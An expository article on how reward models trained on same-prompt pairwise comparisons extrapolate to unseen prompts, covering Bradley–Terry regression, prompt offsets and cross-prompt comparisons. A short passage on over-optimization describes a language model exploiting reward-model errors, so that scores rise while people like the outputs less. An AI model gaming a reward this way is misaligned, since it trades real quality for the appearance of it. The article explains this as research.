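# How reward models extrapolate pairwise preferences to prompts never compared

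## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what a new prompt asks of it

A reward model is a statistical model that scores a language model's responses. It takes a prompt (the text someone types in) and one response, and outputs a number that is higher for responses people are more likely to prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then use its scores in place of human judgments.

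Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, and they can cover only a limited number of prompts. Developers then use the reward model to score responses to other prompts, for which no comparisons exist. Whether those scores are meaningful depends on what the model learned from the comparisons.

### Collecting comparisons

Suppose the prompt is "How do I unblock a kitchen sink?" and a language model has written two responses. One lists seven steps and the tools for each. The other is shorter, and half of it is a warning against mixing drain cleaners. A paid labeler reads both and picks one, and this recorded choice is called a comparison.

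In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn to continue the conversation. They could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest as wins of equal weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, notes that other projects also reduce graded answers to a binary choice. So the training data usually record which response won but not by how much.

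OpenAI collected more comparisons per prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. Language models now supply many of the judgments too, which is much cheaper than hiring people.

Labelers often disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Given how often labelers disagree, an accuracy of 70% is close to the rate at which a second person would have made the same choice.

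### From choices to scores

The rule that links choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that it beats item $j$ is $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, the formula for two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

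$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. If the model gives the seven-step sink response 2.6 and the cautious one 1.4, the gap is 1.2. Since $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$ is about 0.77, the model predicts that 77% of labelers would pick the seven-step response. Scores of 102.6 and 101.4 would give the same prediction.

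Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the loss is $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. If the labeler picked the seven steps, the gap is 1.2 and the loss is 0.26. If the labeler picked the cautious response, the gap is −1.2 and the loss is 1.46. The training algorithm then changes the model to increase the gap, with an adjustment proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.23 when the model had the order right and 0.77 when it had the order wrong. The formula therefore gives the largest adjustments to pairs in the wrong order, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) places them at pairs with similar scores. The whole procedure is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes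 it.

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows limited extrapolation, because odds multiply. If people prefer response A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, the formula predicts that they prefer A to C at 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C. But this works only when a chain of comparisons connects the two responses, and in ordinary data no chain connects a response about sinks to a response about anything else. Extending preferences to a new prompt therefore requires something beyond the formula.

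### The network behind the score

A reward model is built on a language model and computes its score from the text instead of looking it up in a list of ratings, so it can score any text. In Zermelo's setting, by contrast, each chess player has a rating, and a player who has never played has none.

Lambert describes the standard design. Developers take a pretrained language model, which converts the prompt and response into long vectors of numbers called hidden states, and attach a small linear layer, the scalar head, to the hidden state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the head's weights and usually those of the network beneath it, commonly in a single pass over the data because further passes tend to overfit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* still treats this design as standard in late 2026, with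 sizes from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

The reward model therefore scores a response to a new prompt with the same weights it used for the sink responses. In statistical terms, the score is a regression on learned features. The score has some basis if the features that made people prefer one sink response to another also appear in responses to the new prompt, and if people care about them in the same way. Otherwise, the model still returns a normal-looking score.

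### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a larger N gives a higher expected reward, with diminishing returns. That reward is the model's own score, so if the score is systematically wrong, a larger N makes it more likely that the chosen response exploits the error.

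In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This stage usually runs on prompts without comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate. For InstructGPT, an early example, OpenAI trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

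Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models against a reward model for summaries, with varying amounts of optimization. A little optimization produced summaries that labelers liked better. With much more, the scores kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less, until high scores went with summaries that people disliked. The usual safeguard is a penalty that grows as the language model's responses drift from those it gave before reinforcement learning. On familiar prompts, this helps keep responses similar to those in the comparisons, but it helps much less on a prompt where even the original responses are unlike anything in the comparisons.

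Developers also use scores to filter training data. They generate several responses to each of many prompts, then train the language model on the high scorers. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Choosing the best response to each prompt keeps one from every prompt, while choosing the best five overall keeps two from the third prompt and none from the fifth. Choosing the best overall is risky because it compares scores across prompts, and adding a constant to every score on one prompt would not change how well the scores fit the training comparisons.

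For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers now run reinforcement learning on the result instead of a reward model's score. Reward models remain useful where no such check exists, as with much ordinary advice.

### Three kinds of novelty

The term "new prompt" covers several different problems. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) separate two of them in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*.

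In prompt shift, the prompts come from a different source from the training prompts. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit post summaries and tested them on comparisons of news article summaries, using the same labelers for both. In response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source. To test this, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had a Llama 3 model write new responses.

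Criterion change is a change in what people prefer, and Bai and colleagues report a stark case of it. Anthropic collected one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness, the latter using requests designed to draw out bad behaviour. When the researchers trained a reward model on either set alone, its accuracy on the other set was far below the 50% expected from chance, which means it had learned something relevant but applied it backwards. Training on a mixture of both sets largely fixed this, especially in larger models, so one reward model can apply different criteria to different prompts, provided that the comparisons show where each applies.

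LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the effects of prompt shift and response shift separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small reward model and a set of English summaries, then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Pairwise accuracy |
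|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Accuracy fell over three times as much with new responses as with new prompts. The smaller drop in the second row is only limited reassurance, because the prompts were changed by translation. Translation preserves meaning, so the criterion for a good response should stay the same, but a new subject might change it. LeVine and colleagues also found that accuracy fell less than they expected when they replaced the prompts with random words. If a model's score hardly depends on the prompt, changing the prompt will have little effect on accuracy, so a small drop may not show that the model applies the right criterion to new prompts.

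Extrapolation worked better for Stiennon and colleagues. Their larger reward model, trained on Reddit summaries, agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, nearly as often as the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). But a summary of a news article is good for much the same reasons as a summary of a Reddit post.

Outside controlled experiments, the three kinds of novelty tend to occur together. People and language models write responses to fit the prompt, so a new subject brings new kinds of response. It also changes what is at stake for the reader, and therefore what the reader wants. New data often come with new labelers and instructions. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about moving between preference datasets, where prompts, response styles, labeling rules and preferences may all differ at once.

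Their results show that performance on familiar data can be a poor guide to performance on other data. In one experiment they trained a large reward model on a smaller one's labels for comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The large model beat the small one by 0.33 percentage points on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons and by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback, but lost by 2.61 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. All three datasets are nominally about helpfulness.

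### How-to questions and medicine doses

Suppose each response has only two features, detail and caution, each scored from 0 to 4. A real hidden state has thousands of features, and few of them have names. Detail measures specifics such as steps, quantities and tools. Caution measures warnings, admitted limits and advice to check with someone qualified. The seven-step sink response has detail 3 and caution 1, and the shorter one has detail 1 and caution 3.

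All the training prompts are how-to questions about blocked sinks, squeaky doors, and limescale in kettles. Labelers mostly prefer the more detailed answer. The developer then uses the reward model to score answers to questions about medicine doses, which none of the comparisons covered.

Someone asks how much ibuprofen a six-year-old can have. One response gives little more than a dose in milligrams and a schedule. The other asks for the child's weight, refers to the leaflet, and suggests calling a pharmacist if the child takes any other medicine. Suppose these responses have the same values for detail and caution as the two sink responses. If the score depends only on those two features, the scores are again 2.6 and 1.4, and the model again predicts that 77% of people would choose the more detailed response.

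That could be right. The parent did ask for a number, and a response made up of warnings is not much use at two in the morning. It could also be badly wrong, and no number of comparisons about sinks will settle which it is. Bai and colleagues report a similar failure. On a test question about how US presidential elections work, the better response admitted to not knowing. The worse one was fluent and thorough but wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Their reward models strongly favoured the worse one. People had written both responses, while the training comparisons contained only model-written text, so response shift may be part of the explanation.

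For each score on a dose question, the developer has to decide whether to use it, check it against fresh human judgments, or reject it and rely on something else, such as a human reviewer. The answer can differ within a single prompt. If two dose responses are equally cautious but differ in detail, the how-to comparisons are probably a fair guide, and the developer might use the scores. The choice between giving the milligram figure and suggesting a call to the pharmacist depends on how people trade detail against caution when a child's health is involved, so those scores need checking. If one of the responses is a table of doses by body weight, a format that no how-to answer used, there may be no good reason to trust its score.

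## Predicting scores from features: paired-comparison models with covariates

The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item one strength and uses no other information about it. That strength affects only the comparisons that include the item, so if there are none, every value fits the data equally well. If an item won its only comparison, raising its strength always makes the data more probable, so the best fit is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this: for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Responses to different prompts cannot meet this condition because no comparisons connect them.

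Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models and the items being scored are the models themselves. The arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. In theory, estimating N scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, which for 130 models is several hundred. A preference dataset with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in just one. With 100,000 responses, there are 50,000 comparisons, while N log N is above a million. Ranking the arena's models is also easier because people have already voted on them, while a reward model has to score text that did not exist when the labelers made their choices.

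### Regression on feature differences

The way out is to stop estimating a separate score for each item. Sports analysts do this when a new team joins a league: they predict its strength from things like its players and its funding. Springall (1973), in *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, brought the idea to paired comparisons, with an example from food testing. Each item $i$ has a list of measured features $f_i$ (statisticians call them covariates), and its score is a weighted sum of them, $r_i = w^\top f_i$, with the same weights $w$ for every item. The reward gap is then

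$$r_i - r_j = w^\top (f_i - f_j),$$

so fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison is one row of data. The inputs are the feature differences, and the outcome records which item won.

The data now have to determine perhaps two weights instead of 100,000 scores, and comparisons about sinks, doors and kettles all help to estimate the same two. Once the developer has estimated them, any item with known features has a score, even if nobody has compared it. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) points out that the regression has no intercept, because a constant added to every score cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

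In the sink example, weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on caution produce the scores of 2.6 and 1.4. Suppose the developer adds how-to comparisons about ladders and fuse boxes, where labelers care more about warnings, and fits the model again. The weight on detail stays at 0.8 and the weight on caution rises to 0.5. Someone then asks about a leaking tap, which no comparison covered, and one response has one more point of detail and one less point of caution than the other. The feature difference is (1, −1), so the score gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the model predicts that 57% of people would choose the more detailed response.

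The scalar head of a modern reward model is Springall's formula with learned features in place of measured ones.

### What the features leave out

Two recipes with the same amounts of sugar and salt can still taste different. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, allow for this by giving each item a score of its own on top of the feature part:

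$$r_i = u_i + w^\top f_i.$$

Without a further rule, the same total score can be split between the features and $u_i$ in many ways. For example, raising the weight on caution by 0.1 and lowering each response's $u_i$ by 0.1 times its caution leaves every total unchanged. Fan and colleagues therefore require the $u_i$ to add up to zero and to have no correlation with any feature. The feature weights then account for everything the features can explain, and $u_i$ is what remains.

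For a new item, $u_i$ is unknown, because estimating it takes comparisons that involve the item. The natural guess is the average, zero, which gives the same prediction as Springall's model. The larger the $u_i$ tend to be, the less accurate that prediction is. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a statistics package, gives an example in which a lizard's fighting ability is predicted from its body length plus a random term for the individual, with a standard deviation of 1.13. For two lizards of equal length that have never fought, the predicted chances are 50–50. But the difference between their random terms has a standard deviation of about 1.6, and with a difference of that size, one of them would win 83% of the time. Adding head length and throat colour to the model reduced the random term's standard deviation only to 1.11, so the features still left out most of what makes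 a lizard win.

A standard reward model has no $u_i$, so two responses with the same hidden state get the same score, even if people clearly prefer one. A large network can probably make up for this on its training data by memorizing individual responses, but memorizing one response doesn't help it score another.

### Why features of the prompt cancel

Prompts also have features, such as their subject, their length, and whether the person sounds worried. Adding these to the regression on their own doesn't change the predicted preference between two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't let the model treat medical questions differently.

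Let $m$ be 1 for a question about medicine doses and 0 for any other prompt, and let $d$ and $c$ be a response's detail and caution. Suppose the score is

$$r = a\,m + w_d\,d + w_c\,c.$$

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both scores contain $a\,m$, and the gap is

$$w_d\,(d_1-d_2) + w_c\,(c_1-c_2).$$

The number $a$ has dropped out. It affects no prediction about which response people prefer, and no comparison within a prompt can reveal it. For the prompt to influence the choice, the score must contain a term that combines the prompt with the response, which statisticians call an interaction. The simplest is a product. Adding $v\,m\,c$ to the score turns the gap into

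$$w_d\,(d_1-d_2) + (w_c + v\,m)\,(c_1-c_2).$$

Caution now has a weight of $w_c$ on ordinary prompts and $w_c + v$ on dose questions. With more features, the same algebra gives every prompt its own list of weights,

$$w(x) = w + V^\top p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ lists the features of prompt $x$, and the table $V$ has one coefficient for each pairing of a prompt feature with a response feature. If $V$ is zero, people's criteria are the same on every prompt, as far as the model is concerned.

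Symmetry also shows that a feature of the prompt alone cannot by itself favour either response. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, lets each comparison have its own features but requires them to change sign when the two items swap places, because whatever helps one side hurts the other. A feature of the prompt alone has the same value whichever response comes first, so it can meet this requirement only if it is zero. Similarly, the city where a baseball game is played favours neither team in itself, but playing at home helps a team. In the baseball data in *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, home advantage multiplies a team's odds of winning by 1.35.

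Statisticians had worked on this problem for judges long before reward models existed. *Modelling the effect of subject‐specific covariates in paired comparison studies* (Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser, 1998) analyses the choices of students at the Vienna University of Economics, who compared pairs of six European business schools for a semester abroad. The student corresponds to the prompt, since the same student judges both schools in a comparison. The slides *Paired Comparisons* (Dittrich and Hatzinger, 2009) give the equation. It has a term for each group of students, labelled a nuisance term because it contains no information about preferences, and a separate term for each combination of a school and a group, and only these combination terms can change which school wins.

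Cattelan fits a similar model to the choices of 303 of these students, using a normal curve instead of a logistic one. A student's traits, such as age or knowledge of French, can enter the model only in combination with a school. For example, good French adds 0.65 to the score of Paris, and good Italian adds 1.00 to the score of Milan. For a management student with good English and French, the model gives a 46% chance of preferring London to Paris and a 13% chance of no preference. For the same student without good French, the same formula gives a 71% chance of preferring London.

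A reward model reads the prompt and response together, so it can learn interactions between them. Some of its features are already interactions, such as whether the response answers the question. But the training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. To learn that a criterion matters more on some prompts than on others, the model needs comparisons in which people applied it differently. Such comparisons were common in Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, but would be rare in a dataset containing only questions about sinks.

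### The weight of caution on a dose question

None of the developer's comparisons concern medicine, so $m$ and the product $m\,c$ are 0 in every row of the training data, and any value of $v$ fits equally well. A regression that leaves the term out, or shrinks unsupported weights to zero, will score dose questions with the how-to weights.

Suppose that people give caution a weight of 1.5 when the question is about a dose, so that the true $v$ is 1. One response again has one more point of detail and one less of caution. The true gap is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, so only 33% of people would choose the more detailed response. The model still predicts 57% and therefore ranks the wrong response first. More how-to comparisons would shrink the standard errors of the two weights but would not move the prediction closer to 33%. If the two responses had equal caution and differed only by one point of detail,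 the gap would be 0.8 under either set of weights, and the prediction of 69% would be right.

The prediction depends on which features describe the prompts. Suppose the developer describes prompts by how dangerous the task is instead of by subject. The training comparisons include dangerous tasks, such as work on fuse boxes, and safe ones, such as fixing squeaky doors, so the regression can estimate how much danger adds to the weight on caution. The weight of 0.5 is an average, too high for doors and too low for fuse boxes. A question about a dose then gets the weight for dangerous tasks, even though the training data has no medical comparisons. Preferences about criteria can carry over to a new subject in this way because the new prompt shares a feature with old prompts, and that feature changed what people wanted. The prediction could still be wrong, because the danger of falling off a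 ladder and the danger of poisoning a child may not affect people's choices by the same amount.

A neural network does something like this without anyone naming the features. Its hidden state for a dose question may well resemble those for other risky requests, because its pretraining data included plenty of text about both. But the developer cannot tell from the how-to comparisons whether this is the right resemblance for predicting preferences.

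### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained on enough comparisons can recover the true reward, up to a constant. Their theorem assumes that a known function, the embedding, turns each prompt and response into $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true reward depends only on those numbers. In practice, developers usually train the embedding too. The reward must also be smooth. The number $\beta$ measures its smoothness, and $\beta = 2$ means roughly that the function's slopes and curvature are bounded. Another number, $\alpha$, ranges from 0 to 1 and describes how rare it is for one response to be almost certain to win, with 0 imposing no restriction. The network must also be a suitable size, and training must come close to the best possible fit.

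Under these assumptions, the error in the predicted probabilities goes to zero as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. The measure of error is a capped form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Leaving aside the network's depth and some logarithmic factors, the bound on it shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}.$$

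The bound on the error in the reward gap shrinks only with the square root of this, and it is looser for pairs in which one response nearly always wins. The exponent gets very small when $d$ is large. With $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0$, it is $2/(2+d)$:

| Numbers in the embedding ($d$) | Exponent | Increase in comparisons that halves this term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 64 times |
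| 100 | 0.02 | about $2\times10^{15}$ times |
| 4,096 | 0.0005 | about $10^{617}$ times |

Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. At that dimension, a million comparisons reduce the term by less than 1%, and the logarithmic factors grow faster than the term shrinks until $n$ has more than 1,700 digits. The bound is therefore of no practical use for a reward model of this kind.

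Reward models clearly learn faster than that. The rate is for the worst case among smooth functions of 4,096 numbers, and people's preferences are presumably much simpler. If preferences depend on only a few directions in the hidden state, or are close to linear in it, far fewer comparisons are enough. In that case, reward models succeed because pretraining produced features that make preferences easy to learn, and the theorem takes those features as given.

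A more basic limit for new prompts is that the theorem averages error over pairs drawn from the same source as the training comparisons. A kind of prompt that never occurs there contributes nothing to the average, however wrong its scores are. For example, a reward function that weighs caution at 0.5 everywhere makes the same predictions about how-to comparisons as one that weighs it at 0.5 on how-to questions and 1.5 on dose questions. If the embedding separates the two subjects, both functions can be as smooth as the theorem requires, and the developer could not choose between them even with infinitely many how-to comparisons.

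### Prompt-to-Leaderboard: weights that vary with the prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, built a model whose weights depend on the prompt and tested it at scale. They were motivated by a weakness of Chatbot Arena's main ranking, which averages over all prompts. Only 0.6% of the arena's prompts involve SQL, a language for querying databases, so the overall ranking is little help to someone looking for the best model for SQL. A stable ranking for SQL alone needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, or around a million arena votes in total, and collecting enough votes to rank models on a single prompt is infeasible.

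Prompt-to-Leaderboard is a language model that reads a prompt and outputs one coefficient for each of 130 language models. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two coefficients into the chance that a voter would prefer one model's response to the other's on that prompt. This is Springall's regression with two changes: the only feature of a response is which model wrote it, and a network computes the weights from the text of the prompt. If the network gave the same output for every prompt, the result would be the ordinary arena ranking.

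Frick and colleagues took pretrained models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters and replaced the next-token prediction layer with a linear layer that outputs the coefficients. They trained each model in a single pass over up to 1.5 million votes. One version also uses votes that both responses were bad.

"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" tested its predictions on 41,507 votes left out of training. Measured by the training loss, the ordinary ranking predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin flip, and the best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard improved on the ordinary ranking by several times that margin. This suggests that which model people prefer depends heavily on the prompt. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would do substantially better than an early GPT-4o on arithmetic and substantially worse on suspenseful horror stories.

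Frick and colleagues also used the coefficients to route each prompt to the model with the highest predicted coefficient. In January 2025 they entered four such routers in the arena, each choosing among 34 models. All four beat the best of those models, Gemini-exp-1206, which scored 1364. The best router scored 1389 and took first place. On the arena's scale, a 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes. The lead was 51 points when they compared each system on its worst category of prompt, as one would expect if routing helps mainly by avoiding models' weak spots. The top router had 1.5 billion parameters and beat larger versions, which Frick and colleagues attributed to statistical noise.

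Results were weaker on LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers. The largest router scored 59.3, against 59.2 for the best single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every smaller router scored below both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with scores from 54.9 to 58.4, although Frick and colleagues write that much smaller versions also match or exceed the top single models. Still, the largest router learned only from people's votes and matched the best single model chosen with hindsight. The test used new prompts and scored answers for correctness instead of preference, although some topics overlapped, since arena users also ask about mathematics and code.

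This doesn't prove that the weights extrapolate to any prompt. At 0.6% of 1.5 million, the training data would contain about 9,000 votes on SQL, so although a particular SQL question may be new to the system, it has trained on other SQL questions. The how-to developer has no votes on medicine doses, so the network would have to find the right weights from votes on other subjects.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard also scores language models rather than individual responses. It produces its coefficients before any response exists, so a careful answer and a careless one from the same model get the same score. A developer therefore cannot use it for best-of-N selection among one model's responses, or to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. A language model released after Prompt-to-Leaderboard was trained has no coefficient until people vote on its responses.

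## What comparisons within one prompt leave undetermined

In the regression with a term for medicine questions, the number $a$ dropped out because both responses answered the same prompt. The same thing happens to anything that depends on the prompt alone. Take any reward $r$ and any function $c$ of the prompt, and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

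and equal gaps give equal probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this proof. The amount $c(x)$ is the prompt offset. Since $r$ and $r'$ have the same training loss, no number of same-prompt comparisons can tell them apart.

Classical paired-comparison theory treats responses as dots in a graph, with a line between any two that someone has compared. If the graph is connected, the choice probabilities determine every score up to a single constant. Hamilton and colleagues' condition for finite estimates is stricter than connectedness. If the graph is in several pieces, each piece has its own free constant. Same-prompt comparisons produce at least one piece per prompt, so InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts left at least 33,000 free constants.

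Springall's regression scores everything with the same weights and leaves $c(x)$ out of the formula. With the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the seven-step sink response scores 2.6, and a dose response with one point each of detail and caution scores 1.0. The difference of 1.6 depends on the assumption that $c(x)$ can be left out, which the comparisons cannot test.

### Uses in which the offset cancels

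Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response to a single prompt, so adding the same offset to every response's score doesn't change which one it picks. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses to a prompt correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whatever scores it gives them.

In reinforcement learning a correct ranking is not enough, because the sizes of the gaps matter too, but the offset still cancels. The usual objective is the expected score minus the drift penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the original language model. For each prompt, the best possible policy (the probabilities with which the language model gives each response) is

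$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the policy does not change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation. *From Approximation to Emergence* solves the formula above for $r$ and gets

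$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\rho(x,y)$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $Z(x)$ is the denominator of the formula above. The last term is a prompt offset, so DPO can ignore it. Anyone who later uses the first term alone as a score should remember that the offset is missing. Its level carries no information about whether a prompt's responses are good overall, because the policy's probabilities add up to one on every prompt.

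A training run only approximates the best policy. If an algorithm weights its updates by raw scores, an offset $c(x)$ does not change the average direction of the updates, but a large offset makes them noisier. Many algorithms therefore generate several responses to a prompt and subtract the mean score from each response's score. This removes the offset exactly, because the mean also contains $c(x)$.

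### Uses in which the offset matters

Problems arise when a developer compares scores from different prompts or applies one fixed threshold to all of them. For example, a developer might want to keep the best three of six responses as training data, where three responses answer a question about a leaking tap and three answer a question about ibuprofen dosage. In the table, the share of reviewers who would accept a response is the logistic function of its true score, so a true score of 0 means that half would accept it. The reward model gets the score differences within each prompt exactly right, but it adds an offset of 3 to every score on the ibuprofen question.

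| Response | True score | Reviewers who would accept it | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Tap 2 | 0.6 | 65% | 0.6 |
| Tap 3 | −0.2 | 45% | −0.2 |
| Dose 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 3.4 |
| Dose 2 | −0.5 | 38% | 2.5 |
| Dose 3 | −1.3 | 21% | 1.7 |

The filter keeps all three dose responses, including the worst of the six responses, and discards the best. Reviewers would accept 40% of what it keeps and 64% of what it discards. No test on same-prompt comparisons would reveal this fault, because the reward model would score perfectly on it. Keeping the top response to each prompt would have worked here, but that rule keeps a response even when every response to the prompt is bad.

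A threshold, such as "show the answer only if it scores above 1", fails in the same way. Comparing two language models' average scores on the same prompts avoids the problem, because each prompt's offset enters both averages and cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. But if one model averages 1.9 on how-to questions and 0.8 on dose questions, the difference could come entirely from the prompts' offsets. So could a fall in the average over time if users' questions are changing.

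The offset also affects some decisions about how much computing to spend. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a charge for computing cost. The router compares scores for the same prompt, so the offset cancels. It would not cancel under a rule that sent every prompt with a predicted score below 1 to the expensive model, or one that kept generating responses until one scored above 2.

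### Where a network's offset comes from

The score a reward model gives on a new prompt includes an offset shared by every response to that prompt. Suppose training changes only the scalar head and the layers beneath it stay fixed. Each weight in the head then changes in proportion to the difference between the two responses' values of the corresponding hidden number. If a hidden number depends only on the prompt, that difference is always zero, so the weight stays the same apart from the slight shrinkage that some training recipes apply to all weights. A weight that starts at 0.7 ends at about 0.7, and it adds that much to the score of every response on any prompt where the hidden number is 1. Thousands of comparisons about medicine doses would not correct this weight, although they would correct the weight on a hidden number that tracks how cautious a response is.

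In practice, developers usually train the lower layers too, and most hidden activations depend on both the prompt and the response. Training can then shift the general level of the scores on a prompt, but only as a side effect of fitting the score differences between responses. The general level on a new prompt depends on the architecture, the initial weights and these side effects, and the comparisons provide no check on it.

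A reward model's average score for a prompt can be partly predicted from the prompt itself. Hasanaliyev and colleagues had five language models write 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, then averaged a reward model's scores for each pair of prompt and language model. They trained a linear model to predict these averages from an embedding of the prompt. On held-out prompts, it explained 46% to 59% of the variance for one reward model and 22% to 45% for two others, though almost none within mathematics for one of those two. They call this somewhat surprising, since the Bradley–Terry model leaves the averages undetermined.

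They offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Training data usually have many prompts with few responses each, which may lead a network to learn a single scale. Labelers may also dislike some responses, such as refusals, on any prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point. Either could make scores from different prompts more comparable than the proof guarantees. But a prompt's average score can be predictable without being correct, because it combines the true quality of the responses with the offset. An offset that rose steadily with prompt length, for example, would be easy to predict but meaningless.

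### Comparing answers to different prompts

The direct remedy is to have annotators compare a response to one prompt with a response to another, which adds lines between the pieces of the graph. Joining $P$ pieces takes at least $P-1$ such comparisons. Educational testing similarly links two exams by including the same anchor items in both.

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons in simulation. They used six base models, three language models and a fine-tuned version of each, with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. In the main experiment, each reward model learned from 40,000 simulated annotations, either all on pairs of responses to the same prompt or all on randomly matched responses to different prompts. They then ran best-of-N with 500 responses to each test prompt. Cross-prompt training gave better results on both datasets.

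They also varied how similar the same-prompt responses were, by scoring ten responses to each prompt and choosing which two to compare. Cross-prompt comparisons helped most with the two middle-ranked responses, where same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model. Most of this advantage disappeared when they used the best and worst responses instead. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data may well have the same lack of variety.

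Since best-of-N ignores the offset, these gains must come from better ranking of responses within a prompt. The experiment doesn't test whether the reward models learned a correct offset.

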